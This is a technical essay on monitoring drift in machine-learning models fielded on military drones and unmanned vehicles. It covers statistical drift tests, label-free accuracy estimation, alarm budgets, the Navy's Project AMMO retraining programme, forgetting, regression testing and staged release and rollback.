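Users of an interceptor will probably notice a fault quickly, because a drone that gets through is hard to overlook. The search quadrotor's crew will usually never learn of a missed truck, so a fault could last for years. The case for fielding quickly is therefore stronger for the interceptor, at least on this count. The calculation leaves out friendly aircraft that a faulty interceptor might hit, and a single accident of this kind could outweigh several weeks of better defence.

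The base could also keep its old defence running while it tries out the new interceptor. That would limit the harm from a fault and still give soldiers the equipment early. But this only counts as a trial if the unit logs every attempt, including the failures, and someone who isn't promoting the drone scores them. Independent scoring may become harder under Project Agincourt. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects one new task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment, so the organisation that wants to deploy a system could also be the one that scores it.

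## Monitoring fielded models when correct answers are scarce

The owner of a fielded model has to notice when it gets worse, even though nobody labels the video, the radio link carries little data, and some drones never return. Errors are easier to detect in a trial, where somebody knows where every truck is parked.

Lost drones also bias the evidence. Suppose 190 of 200 flights return, and later checks find that the model failed on 19 of those, or 10%. Because the outcomes of the ten lost flights are unknown, the failure rate over all 200 could be anywhere from 9.5% to 14.5%. Crews lose more drones in bad weather and near opponents, where the model may also do worse, so the true rate could be closer to the higher figure. Sending a short summary every few minutes during the flight preserves some of the evidence from drones that don't return.

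### What fits in a few kilobytes

For a 24-minute flight of the search quadrotor, divided into six four-minute checks, the log could look like this.

| Record | Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence histograms | 20 bins for each of four classes in each check | 960 |
| Detection counts | New tracks per class and minute, plus lost tracks | 192 |
| Image statistics | Mean and spread of brightness, contrast and sharpness per minute | 288 |
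| Feature vectors | 32 numbers for each of 60 sampled frames | 1,920 |

The total is 3,360 bytes, which takes 27 seconds to send over a very slow link of 1,000 bits per second. A compressed Full-HD frame of 300 kilobytes would take 40 minutes. The drone can therefore send a few small crops in flight and keep whole frames until it lands. *TinyMLOps* (2022), which covers models on small devices, also suggests logging run time, memory and energy use, and storing statistics until there is a good connection.

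Summaries from different drones should be easy to combine. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes data sketches, which are small records that can be updated with each new value and merged across machines. To get a fleet's average confidence, the base divides the sum of all the drones' confidence scores by their total number of detections. Averaging the drones' averages would give a drone with three detections as much weight as one with 3,000. Histograms can also be merged by adding their counts, but an exact median would require all the original values.

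### From reference set to alarm

A drift monitor compares new data with a reference set recorded in conditions for which the owner has approved the model. It reduces both sets to features, measures the distance between the two sets, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

Each frame must be reduced to a smaller set of features because a Full-HD colour frame contains 6.2 million numbers. The features can be image statistics, confidence scores or values from inside the detector. If the reduction method requires training, Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the guide to the free monitoring library Alibi Detect, recommends training it on data separate from the reference set. Otherwise the method may fit the reference set too closely, and the monitor will then react to harmless differences.

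For a single feature, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of values below each point x in the two groups and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|.

Suppose 40% of 1,000 reference detections have a confidence below 0.6, compared with 55% of 200 new detections. If this is the largest gap at any confidence level, D is 0.15. For groups of n and m independent values, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 1.63 √(1/n + 1/m), or 0.13 here, so the monitor raises an alarm. But if the 200 new detections show only 20 different vehicles, the effective sample size is closer to 20, which raises the threshold to 0.37, and the monitor raises no alarm.

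Testing 32 features separately gives 32 chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by 32, which makes each test less sensitive. Separate tests also miss changes in how features combine. For example, if bright frames used to be sharp and dark ones blurred, and this is now reversed, the distributions of brightness and sharpness may each be unchanged.

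Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole feature vectors. It needs a similarity function, usually k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for very different ones. The width σ determines what counts as different. Then

MMD² = mean k within the reference + mean k within the new data − 2 × mean k between the two.

If these means are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.12. To find out whether that is unusual, the software mixes the two groups, splits them at random and recalculates MMD², and repeats this 999 times. If four of those splits give 0.12 or more, the p-value is (4 + 1) / 1,000, or 0.5%, and a monitor with a 1% limit raises an alarm.

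This calculation is flawed for drones because one flight covers one place in one kind of weather, so it nearly always differs from a reference set that mixes 40 flights, even if the model performs well on that flight. A better threshold comes from comparing each approved flight with the others and noting how large the distances normally get. Estimating a 1% false-alarm rate this way takes at least 100 flights.

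DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* demonstrates a monitor that similarly sets its baseline from two samples of approved data. The monitor measures entropy, which is high when a detector spreads its confidence over several classes. The example uses a YOLOv8 detector and 200 pictures per group. A further group of everyday photographs had a distance 0.20 times the baseline, while drone pictures of the sea had a distance 3.43 times the baseline. The monitor separated the two groups correctly, but a change from street level to open water is easy to detect.

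Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, evaluated three free toolkits on aerial photographs. They trained networks to recognise types of scene, such as a beach, and then checked whether the toolkits could detect a switch to pictures from other collections. Most tests detected the change more often with 64 images than with 16. The Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two distributions instead of taking the largest gap, did well even with 16. Methods that judge each image separately mostly took under a millisecond, but to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, they would also have flagged at least 83% of the familiar ones.

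The timings come from a server graphics card and exclude the time needed to collect enough images. At one frame every four seconds, collecting 64 images takes more than four minutes. The main results for groups of images also cover only shifted data, so they don't measure how often the tests would raise false alarms.

### Twelve false alarms a day

If 200 vehicles each fly once a day with six checks per flight, the fleet undergoes 1,200 checks a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that produces 12 false alarms a day, or about 4,400 a year. If each takes 20 minutes to investigate, they require four hours of work every day.

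Requiring two alarms in a row reduces the load. The table gives the chance of catching a real change within one flight, assuming the checks are independent.

| Rule | False alarms per day | Strong drift (80% chance of an alarm per check) | Weak drift (30% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 12 | over 99% | 88% |
| Two alarms in a row | 0.1 | 97% | 33% |

The second rule works well for strong drift but misses two thirds of the weak cases. Its false-alarm figure is also too low, because an odd-looking field may stay in view for several checks. If a false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another at the next check, about three flights a day will still produce two in a row.

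Pooling alarms across vehicles helps detect weak but widespread drift. If the fleet is expected to produce 12 false alarms a day, 23 or more would occur by chance only about once a year. If snow raises the alarm rate from 1% to 3% on every vehicle, the fleet reaches 23 alarms on about 99% of days, whereas any one vehicle raises an alarm on only 17% of its flights. Pooling does little to detect a fault in a single drone, such as a scratched lens, because even six alarms from that drone bring the expected total only to 18, which is below the threshold of 23. The owner therefore needs an alarm rule for each vehicle as well as one for the fleet.

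A shared log helps to find the cause of drift alarms. *Monitoring and Adapting ML Models on Mobile Devices* (2023) describes a system that stores the time, device, weather, location and alarm status of each check, then searches for conditions in which alarms are common. Suppose there are 24 alarms in a day, 13 of them from the 40 checks over snow. The alarm rate is 33% over snow and 0.9% elsewhere, which suggests that snow is the cause even though some individual alarms are false. Where links are poor, neighbouring devices can limit what they exchange to votes on whether drift has occurred, as in *LE3D* (2022).

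### Drift without lost accuracy, and the reverse

If the quadrotor's unit moves from dark farmland to pale sand, brightness and contrast change in every frame and the monitor raises repeated alarms, even though trucks may stand out just as well as before. If drivers in the old area start covering their trucks with good camouflage nets, recall falls sharply but the monitor raises no alarm, because the frames look like ordinary woodland and the model returns no boxes, just as it would on a quiet day.

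In Almansour and Tonguz's tests, the same change in images lowered one network's accuracy by 13.8 percentage points and another's by only 7.4, so a distance between the two sets of images can't predict both losses. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) points out that monitors that don't use labels cannot reliably detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same.

Ordinary drift tests can also miss a known loss of accuracy when the inputs do change. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) ran five common drift tests on CIFAR-10.1, a newer version of a popular image set. Classifiers make more mistakes on the newer version. With 50 images at a time and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, the tests raised an alarm in 4 to 12% of trials, no better than chance. On microscope slides from a different hospital, the same tests detected the change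 in 23 to 89% of trials.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, D3M, gives the network's last layer a range of plausible weights and counts how often the resulting answers disagree with the usual one. It raises an alarm when disagreement exceeds the level seen on approved data. D3M detected 74% of the CIFAR-10.1 cases and 99% of the slide cases, and it runs without the training data, which makes it practical for small computers. Its detection rate was erratic on a small heart-disease dataset, averaging 69% with a standard deviation of 33 points. The tests used classifiers, so they don't cover the harder case of an object detector that misses small trucks.

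Researchers also need a rule for deciding when a loss of accuracy is harmful. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses 1,280 labelled examples and calls a shift benign if accuracy falls by less than 4.8 points, because a smaller fall could be chance. This rule is sensible for scoring monitors, but an owner shouldn't use it as a safety limit. A real loss of four points would count as benign, and with a quarter as many labels the threshold would double to almost ten points.

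### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods go further and estimate the accuracy itself. Each replaces the missing labels with an assumption.

| Method | How it works | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Uses the mean confidence as the estimated accuracy | Confidence scores are still calibrated |
| Thresholded confidence | Finds the score below which the share of test examples equals the error rate, then counts new scores below it | Scores still relate to errors as they did in the test |
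| Reweighting | Gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new data | The right answer for a given input has not changed |
| Disagreement | Counts how often two models give different answers | The models make different mistakes |
| Output matching | Compares the model's outputs with the class frequencies in training | Class frequencies have not changed |

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about where the change comes from. When a vehicle with a faulty sensor enters a new landscape, several of these assumptions can fail.

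Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, show that the confidence methods can fail badly. They used 71 radar recordings of the sea off Yantai, China, made over three days of varying waves. They trained each detector on one recording and estimated its error rate on the other 70. With mild and severe failures weighted equally, average confidence was wrong by 32 percentage points and thresholded confidence by 27. Both methods underestimated the error rate most when the detector performed worst, because its confidence stayed high when it made mistakes.

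Zang and colleagues' output-matching methods were off by only 2 to 4 points. The radar observed the same two buoys throughout, so class frequencies probably changed little. They are less predictable for a search drone. If trucks appear in half the training examples but only 1% of field examples, a perfect model's outputs will differ from the training frequencies by 49 points, and output matching will estimate its error rate at about 49%.

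Class imbalance also distorts confidence scores, so *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates them separately for each class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a general-purpose foundation model as a second reference, because a model's own outputs carry its biases. A small drone would have trouble running a second large model, but a computer at the base could run one on stored frames.

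Object detectors need different estimates because they can get the box wrong as well as the label. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) disturbs the network slightly, runs it again and measures how far its boxes move. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second run by using the overlapping candidate boxes that a detector normally discards. Many confident candidates around one final box suggest a real object.

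Yoo and colleagues fitted their formula on artificially degraded copies of several image collections, then estimated the strict mAP on a collection they had held out. For vehicles, the typical error was 5.7 points, compared with 11.0 for average confidence. That is too large to distinguish a detector that scores 30% from one that scores 25%. The images were mostly street scenes, and the held-out collections were not degraded. These estimates could help an owner decide which flights to examine first, but they cannot show that a model still meets a 90% requirement.

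### Where true answers can come from

| Source | What it finds well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' reports | False alarms that crews check | Trucks that neither the crew nor the model noticed |
| Labels on randomly chosen frames | Typical errors, including visible misses | Rare failures and well-hidden trucks |
| A second sensor or model | Trucks that only one of the two finds | Errors that both make |
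| Later physical measurements | The size of the error, without human effort | Tasks that produce no such measurement |

Crews will report more if each report takes one click. *ClickBAIT-v2* (2018) describes software for drone missions in which an operator clicks on an object to label it. The software draws a box around the object and follows it through later frames to produce more labels. Like other feedback from crews, these clicks will reveal few objects that the model missed.

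The US Army Research Laboratory has worked with university researchers on drift monitoring that uses human corrections. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models*, Garcia-Rubio and Heck took a YOLO detector trained on thousands of images and tested it on 200 more. They combined its confidence scores with human corrections into a "Drift Avoidance Value" for each type of target, such as tanks and people, to warn users when to retrain. Retraining on the corrected images improved accuracy by 3%.

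The result is encouraging because 200 images take little effort to label. On a test of that size, however, 3% is only six images, which chance could explain. If the same images were used for retraining and testing, part of the gain could also come from memorisation. The published abstract gives no false-alarm rate for the warning. Since people corrected the images, the study supports regular human checks more than monitoring without labels.

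The frames a team labels should include a random sample. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026), which studied how to recognise devices by their network traffic, found that labelling only the examples a drift detector had flagged gave unrepresentative data, and that retraining on them did not fully restore accuracy. A team could spend half its labelling time on flagged frames to find new problems and half on random frames to measure accuracy.

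A few labels give a better estimate of the error rate when combined with a second model's answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) first estimates the error rate on many unlabelled examples by treating the second model's answers as correct, then corrects the bias with a small labelled sample. Suppose the first estimate is 6%. On 100 labelled images, the error rate is 7% when measured against the second model's answers and 12% when measured against the true labels. The corrected estimate is 6 + (12 − 7) = 11%.

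Their method also limits the chance of any false alarm, however long monitoring lasts. By comparison, running a separate test each day, with a 1% false-alarm rate, gives a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. This limit holds only if the labelled images are a random sample. The method also reacts slowly, because it monitors the average error since deployment. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 100 good days, the average takes another 34 days to rise by five percentage points, even with perfect labels. An owner who expects sudden changes should also run a short-term check.

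Finding missed vehicles takes a lot of viewing because most frames are empty. *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector* (Anirudh and Turaga, 2014) borrows pooled testing from the study of diseases. For the quadrotor, a person could look at sheets of 20 image tiles in which the model reported nothing and record only whether each sheet contains a vehicle. If 10 of 100 sheets do, the miss rate per tile is 1 − 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.53%, which is about 53 missed vehicles in 10,000 such tiles. If the model correctly reported 90 others on the same flights, its recall is about 63%.

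Comparing two sensors can also give an estimate of recall. Suppose the thermal camera finds 80 trucks, the daylight camera finds 70, and 60 of these are found by both. The daylight camera found 60 of the 80 thermal detections, which suggests a recall of 75% and a total of about 93 trucks. This holds only if the cameras' misses are independent. If nets hide another 40 trucks, beyond those 93, from both cameras, the daylight camera's true recall is 53%. Comparing two models trained on the same data has the same weakness, as Zang and colleagues point out, because their shared mistakes produce no disagreement.

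Some radio models predict quantities that the vehicle then measures, so their errors can be checked automatically. *LiLib* (2026) describes a drone that predicts how much a signal will weaken on its way to the ground and then measures the actual loss. If the average error over 20 measurements exceeds 4.5 dB, an alarm is triggered and the drone tries its stored models. It uses the best one, or starts a new one if none fits. Four stored models take up only 480 bytes, so drones can easily share them. There is no comparable measurement for checking a model that identifies transmitters.

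### Keep going, narrow the use or switch off

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reviewed recent methods for detecting harmful shifts and found none that included a procedure for responding. The owner should write one before the first flight, since a crew has little time to discuss what an alarm means during a mission. A procedure for the quadrotor might look like this:

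| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| A single alarm, and the sampled frames look normal | Keep going and log the alarm |
| Many alarms in one condition, such as snow | Tell crews not to rely on the model there until someone has labelled enough frames |
| Labelled frames put recall clearly below 90% in one condition | Withdraw approval for that condition |
| A wrong package version, outputs that are always zero, or results that arrive too late | Switch the model off on that vehicle at once |
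| Crews would find more trucks without the model | Switch it off on every vehicle |

The last row requires a figure from the field trial. If crews who watch the video unaided find 60% of trucks, and crews with the model check only the spots it marks, the model does harm once its recall falls below 60%. If it finds 25 of 50 trucks in the labelled frames, the 95% interval is 37 to 63%, which includes 60%, so the evidence is inconclusive. The owner should still switch the model off, because 50% is the best estimate and the decision is easy to reverse.

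Switching off the model is riskier when the autopilot steers by its bounding boxes, so such a vehicle needs a tested alternative, such as hovering, landing or handing control to a pilot. An opponent who learns what triggers an alarm could also set out strange objects to get a sound model switched off. A person should therefore examine some frames before an alarm grounds the whole fleet, and the procedure should set a deadline for this check. For example, if nobody has examined the frames within two days, crews stop relying on the model in the affected condition until somebody has.

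## Retraining, releasing and withdrawing models

When labelled frames show that a model no longer meets its statement of operating conditions, the owner can narrow its use, retrain it or withdraw it. Retraining helps only if the new version reaches the vehicles before conditions change again and keeps the old version's abilities.

### Project AMMO

Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), which updates the models on the US Navy's mine-hunting underwater vehicles, is the best-documented retraining programme for unmanned vehicles. The details differ for a small aircraft because the underwater vehicles use sonar as well as cameras.

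Beck and Plumb (2025) recount in *DIU and CDAO* that the models raised false alarms when the Navy moved the vehicles from one area to another. Beck directed the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and Plumb headed CDAO. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project, told Bloomberg in 2024 that recognising an object on sand is different from recognising it on rock or among debris. A company would have retrained the model and sent out an update quickly, but the Navy's information was spread over separate secure networks, so people had to fly hard drives around and an update took six months. Updates were also slow because software changes had to wait for hardware maintenance, according to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026).

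DIU asked industry for help on 31 May 2022, according to Fiddler AI, one of the five companies it chose. The companies supplied tools for monitoring, retraining and installing models, while Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed the models. DIU's *Latent AI* describes the tool that quantizes and compiles each model for the vehicle's small computer. During an autumn 2023 exercise, the teams collected sensor data, trained new models and returned them to the operators. The vehicles can now receive a model remotely when they surface, so crews no longer have to take them out of the water to install one.

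The early contracts had a ceiling of $7.5 million. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* reports that the 2025 award extended the work beyond mines. A contract worth up to $99.7 million followed in April 2026, while the Navy was clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. In *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026), Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, says that if vehicles were trained on Russian mines in the Baltic, the Navy could have them ready for Iranian mines in a week rather than a year. The Navy would still need images of Iranian mines, and Robinson does not say how long collecting them would take.

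### What the AMMO figures measure

Published figures for the time saved differ by source and date. Domino Data Lab (2024), which connects the other tools, reports the savings for retraining and deployment separately. Its *Mission success* (2025) gives one figure for both, as do Beck and Plumb. Edwards gives a percentage in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*.

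| Source | What became faster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Retraining | 12 months | Two weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Deployment to vehicles | Six months | Two weeks |
| Edwards, June 2024 | Updates during the 2023 exercise | Not given | 97% less time |
| Bloomberg, 2024 | Deployment | Six months | Under a week |
| Beck and Plumb, January 2025 | The whole update | Six months | A few days |
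| Domino Data Lab, June 2025 | The update cycle | Six months | Two weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, August 2026 | Retraining | 12 months | Six days |
| Domino Data Lab, August 2026 | Deployment | Six months | Six days |

A 97% cut from six months leaves five or six days, which matches the latest deployment figure. But Domino still gave a figure of two weeks in 2025, so the table does not show steady improvement. The old figures also conflict, because a full update can't have taken six months if retraining alone took 12 months. The sources probably started counting at different points. If retraining and deployment now take six days each and happen one after the other, a full update takes 12 days.

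None of these accounts includes a recall or false-alarm rate from before or after an update. Officials told Bloomberg that the technology halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions needed ten fewer sailors and were two days shorter. These are real savings, but a model that overlooked more mines could also shorten a search. In Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, Commodore Shaun Lieb says that the Navy could update its models quickly while "remaining confident in their performance", but he gives no numbers. The accounts also don't show how much of the six days goes into testing.

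### Faster loops

DARPA's RACER programme developed driving software for off-road ground vehicles. Its manager, Stuart Young, says in *RACER's finish line* (2026) that retraining for new terrain takes a day instead of weeks. DARPA gives no accuracy figure for the retrained models. Driving models may be easier to update than target-recognition models, because crossing a patch of ground shows that it was passable, while flying past a hidden truck doesn't reveal that the drone missed it.

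In April 2026, Striveworks (2026) announced that it had retrained models within hours during a US Navy demonstration on several vessels. The company says the models stayed accurate when it moved them between vessels and sensors in different sea states, but this is a vendor's account and contains no measurements.

Other systems train models closer to the vehicle or further from it. Unmanned Systems Technology reported in 2026 that DIU had given Vizgard and Syzygy a contract to demonstrate retraining on the devices that run their drone-detection models. Operators would use a map application to flag the model's mistakes and would install a retrained model within hours, and no data would leave the device. This suits units without a reliable link, although the flags would mainly correct false alarms. If 20 devices each retrained their model once a week, the owner would have 80 new versions to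 test after four weeks.

In *AdaptAV* (2026), an autonomous road vehicle uploads its camera stream, and a large model in the cloud guides the retraining of the vehicle's small onboard model. This removes most of the human labelling, but it needs a good data link, and the small model can learn the large model's mistakes. The paper leaves pooling video from several vehicles to future work.

Federated training pools what vehicles have learned without pooling their images. Each vehicle trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the new weights to a server, which averages them:

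w = Σ (n_k / N) w_k,

where vehicle k has weights w_k and n_k of the fleet's N training images. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, describes growing military interest in learning from the battlefield in real time. The weights are small compared with video but not with a slow link. A detector with 20 million weights at 16 bits each sends 40 megabytes, which takes five minutes at one megabit per second and almost four days at 1,000 bits per second. Averaging can also dilute rare experience. If the only vehicle that has flown over snow supplies 100 of 5,000 images, its weights count for 2% of the average. And somebody still has to label each vehicle's images.

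### A release in steps

Suppose monitoring shows that the search quadrotor misses too many vehicles on snow. The hypothetical schedule below covers a new model version from the first images to its release on a fleet of 200 drones.

| Days | Work | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Label images from 12 snow flights and keep four of the flights for testing | Two people agree on almost all labels in a sample |
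| 3 | Retrain on the new images and a selection of old ones | Recall on the four test flights reaches 90% |
| 4 | Run regression tests against the old version | No class or condition falls below its requirement |
| 5 | Quantize and compile the network, then repeat the tests on the onboard computer | Accuracy holds, at 20 frames per second or more |
| 6 | Repeat old attacks, try new ones, and sign the package | The approver accepts the results |
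| 7–13 | Fly the new version on ten drones | No crashes, and at most four false alarms per flight hour |
| 14–20 | Extend it to 50 drones | The same |
| From 21 | Install it on the rest and keep the old package on board | – |

The team could call this a six-day update or a three-week one, the same ambiguity as in the AMMO figures. The schedule is also optimistic, because it includes only four test flights and the team has to return to an earlier step if a condition fails.

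### Forgetting old conditions

If the new training images show only snow, nothing in the retraining protects the model's ability to find vehicles on bare ground.

In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) measured this loss in a detector that finds drones in thermal images. They trained it on three datasets in turn. Most drones in the first were medium-sized, while 88% of those in the third covered fewer than 256 pixels. The table gives the detector's average precision on the first dataset after each round of training.

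| Size of drone in the image | After dataset 1 | After dataset 2 | After dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Small | 57.9% | 55.9% | 6.0% |
| Medium | 71.9% | 68.4% | 7.9% |
| Large | 46.1% | 49.4% | 0.0% |
| All | 67.3% | 64.0% | 6.8% |

The detector lost nine tenths of its original score and reached only 8.3% on the new dataset. Its trained weights changed less in the third round than in the second, so the size of the change is a poor guide to how much a model has forgotten. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the detector got worse at finding large drones because the third dataset contained none.

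The second round of training penalised the network whenever its outputs differed from the old version's, a method called knowledge distillation. The detector kept 95% of its score. It is unclear how much the method helped, because the second dataset also resembled the first more closely and there was no run without the penalty.

Replay, a simpler remedy, mixes old images into the new training data. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the third round with 300 old images, 75 for each size of drone. The final score on the first dataset rose from 6.8% to about 36% when they picked the most typical images of each size, and to about 45% when they picked at random within each size. They ran each version only once, so the difference between 36% and 45% may be due to chance.

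Nae, Barbu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning on the Fly*, taught a small detector five classes one after another: three types of ground vehicle, drones and people. When they replayed 5% of the old images, the average strict mAP was 61% if they selected the images at random and 83% if they selected those on which recall had fallen most. When they replayed 25%, learning new classes no longer lowered the scores on old ones, and the method of selection hardly mattered. The drone footage came from repeated circles in one laboratory, so a model that works over varied countryside may need more old images.

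Both experiments suggest that a few well-chosen old images help a great deal. For the quadrotor, the team can simply take 50 images from each of the coverage table's 36 cells, which gives 1,800 in total and weights rare conditions as much as common ones. Retraining on the device makes this harder, because each device then has to store the old images, and an opponent could obtain them.

### Comparing two versions

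Suppose the old and new versions each process the same 1,000 test images. The new version corrects 40 of the old one's errors and makes 20 new ones, so accuracy rises from 88% to 90%.

McNemar's test looks only at the 60 images on which the two versions differ. If neither version were better, a changed image would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error. With b corrections and c new errors, the test computes

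χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.7,

which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The improvement is unlikely to be chance, and the 95% interval for it runs from 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. But the total does not show where the new errors are.

| Class | Images | Corrected errors | New errors | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 600 | 30 | 0 | 88% | 93% |
| Vans | 200 | 6 | 0 | 88% | 91% |
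| Trucks | 150 | 4 | 0 | 86% | 89% |
| Tractors | 50 | 0 | 20 | 90% | 50% |

The new version is better overall and useless for finding tractors. A release rule based on the average would let it through.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a new error of this kind a negative flip. The negative flip rate here is 20 of 1,000 images, or 2%. Some later work, such as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), divides instead by the number of images the old version got right, which gives 2.3%. Published rates are comparable only if they use the same definition.

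*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) relates flips to forgetting. If the old version was the best so far, the loss in average accuracy equals the negative flip rate minus the rate of corrections. In the example this is 2% − 4% = −2%, so the model has forgotten nothing on average but still makes 20 new errors. In the paper's tests, up to 3 to 6% of the malware that the old version had caught went undetected after an update. Penalising changes to the old version's correct answers cut this by up to half.

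A regression test should have a separate limit for each class and condition. With 36 conditions and a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, about two will seem worse by chance, so the team needs a stricter limit or a second set of images to confirm a loss. If 20 errors on tractors all come from one flight over one tractor, they may be a single mistake.

Whenever the team repairs a failure, it should add images of that failure to the test set so that testing can detect the same failure in later versions. The team should also add some new images for each release, because developers who keep seeing results on the same images will gradually fit the model to them.

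### The first ten vehicles and the way back

Installing a new version on a few vehicles first limits the harm from faults that earlier tests missed. Ten drones that each fly once a day make 70 flights in a week. If a fault causes 5% of flights to fail, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 70 will fail. If it causes 1% to fail, the chance is only about even.

The team should choose vehicles deliberately to cover every hardware type and the most difficult conditions. If ten of the fleet's 200 drones have an older camera, a random selection of ten drones has a 59% chance of including none with that camera.

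These flights reveal crashes, delays and false alarms. To look for missed trucks, the team can run both versions on the recorded video after landing and have a person examine the places where their outputs differ. The quadrotor does not have enough computing time to run both in flight.

To roll back a model, the vehicle needs the whole old package, including its preprocessing code and confidence threshold, because the new threshold may be wrong for the old weights. Storage is rarely a problem, since 20 million weights at 16 bits take up 40 megabytes. The vehicle should be able to return to the old package without a radio link, for instance when the new one fails to start, and the team should practise the rollback before the release.

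A rollback also brings back the old version's faults. The quadrotor would again miss vehicles on snow, so crews need to know which version is running and which limits apply to it. If the owner withdrew the old package because it contained a backdoor, the vehicle should switch to manual search instead of rolling back.

### How much to retest and re-attack

Small updates need tests too. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that even the slightest changes to training caused negative flips in text classifiers, meaning that the new model got inputs wrong that the old one had got right. Retesting only the images that seem most at risk may miss such errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no signal that reliably predicts which correct answers a language model will lose after an update. Vision models may be more predictable, but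 a team would have to demonstrate that before retesting only some images.

Resistance to attack can fall even when ordinary accuracy improves. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, compared seven image classifiers built to resist attacks. When they replaced one with another that was more robust on average, roughly 2 to 6% of the test images became open to attack.

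Further training can make a model much more vulnerable to attack even as it improves the model's results on ordinary images. In one experiment, a robust classifier was trained further to keep an older version's correct answers, using only ordinary images. Its error rate on ordinary images fell from 12.9% to 5.4%, but its error rate under attack rose from 40.7% to 84.1%. Testing only on ordinary images would have missed this damage. When the training also included attacks, the error rates were 11.8% on ordinary images and 40.5% under attack. These were digital attacks on tiny images by someone with full access to the model, so the numbers don't carry over to drones. The result is still a strong reason to repeat attack tests after every retraining.

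A team could match the work to the size of the change.

| Change | Accuracy tests | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A new confidence threshold | Recall and false alarms in every condition, on stored images | Repeat the stored attacks |
| The same weights, newly quantized or compiled | All stored images on the onboard computer, compared one by one with the approved version | Repeat the stored attacks and check for backdoors |
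| Further training on the same classes | Full regression tests and a few flights | Also compute new attacks against the new weights |
| A new class or network design | All tests, including a field trial | A full cooperative assessment |
| A new sensor, vehicle or type of opponent | Revise the operating conditions, collect new data and repeat all tests | Cooperative and adversarial assessments |

Adding a new class appears low in the table because it can cause errors on the existing ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that added classes can reduce the margin by which a model separates existing classes, so that small shifts turn correct answers into errors.

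### Fast updates and thorough approval

If an opponent repaints its trucks every month, a six-month approval process can be pointless, because the approved model will recognise only the old paint. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E, 2024) expects the side that improves its software most rapidly and reliably to have the advantage in future conflicts. *Mean time to effect* reports that the Navy's AI strategy of July 2026 measures the time from raw sensor data to an operational effect.

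The case for thorough approval is that every update can introduce a fault that crews may not notice. A programme that measures only speed also has a reason to shorten its tests. The harder half of DOT&E's advice is to update models "reliably", and the published AMMO figures include no measure of reliability.

Which side is right depends largely on how quickly people notice faults. Suppose 2% of new versions have a serious hidden fault, which remains until the first release after someone notices it.

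| | One release a week | One release every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Expected faulty releases per year | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Expected weeks with a fault, if users notice at once | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Expected weeks with a fault, if noticing takes ten weeks | About 10 | 1.04 |

If users notice faults at once, weekly releases cause no more faulty weeks than half-yearly ones, and the model keeps up with the opponent. If users take ten weeks to notice, weekly releases cause about ten times as many faulty weeks. The example probably overstates this disadvantage, because a half-yearly release contains more changes and is probably more likely to be faulty. A tested rollback would shorten the faults in both columns.

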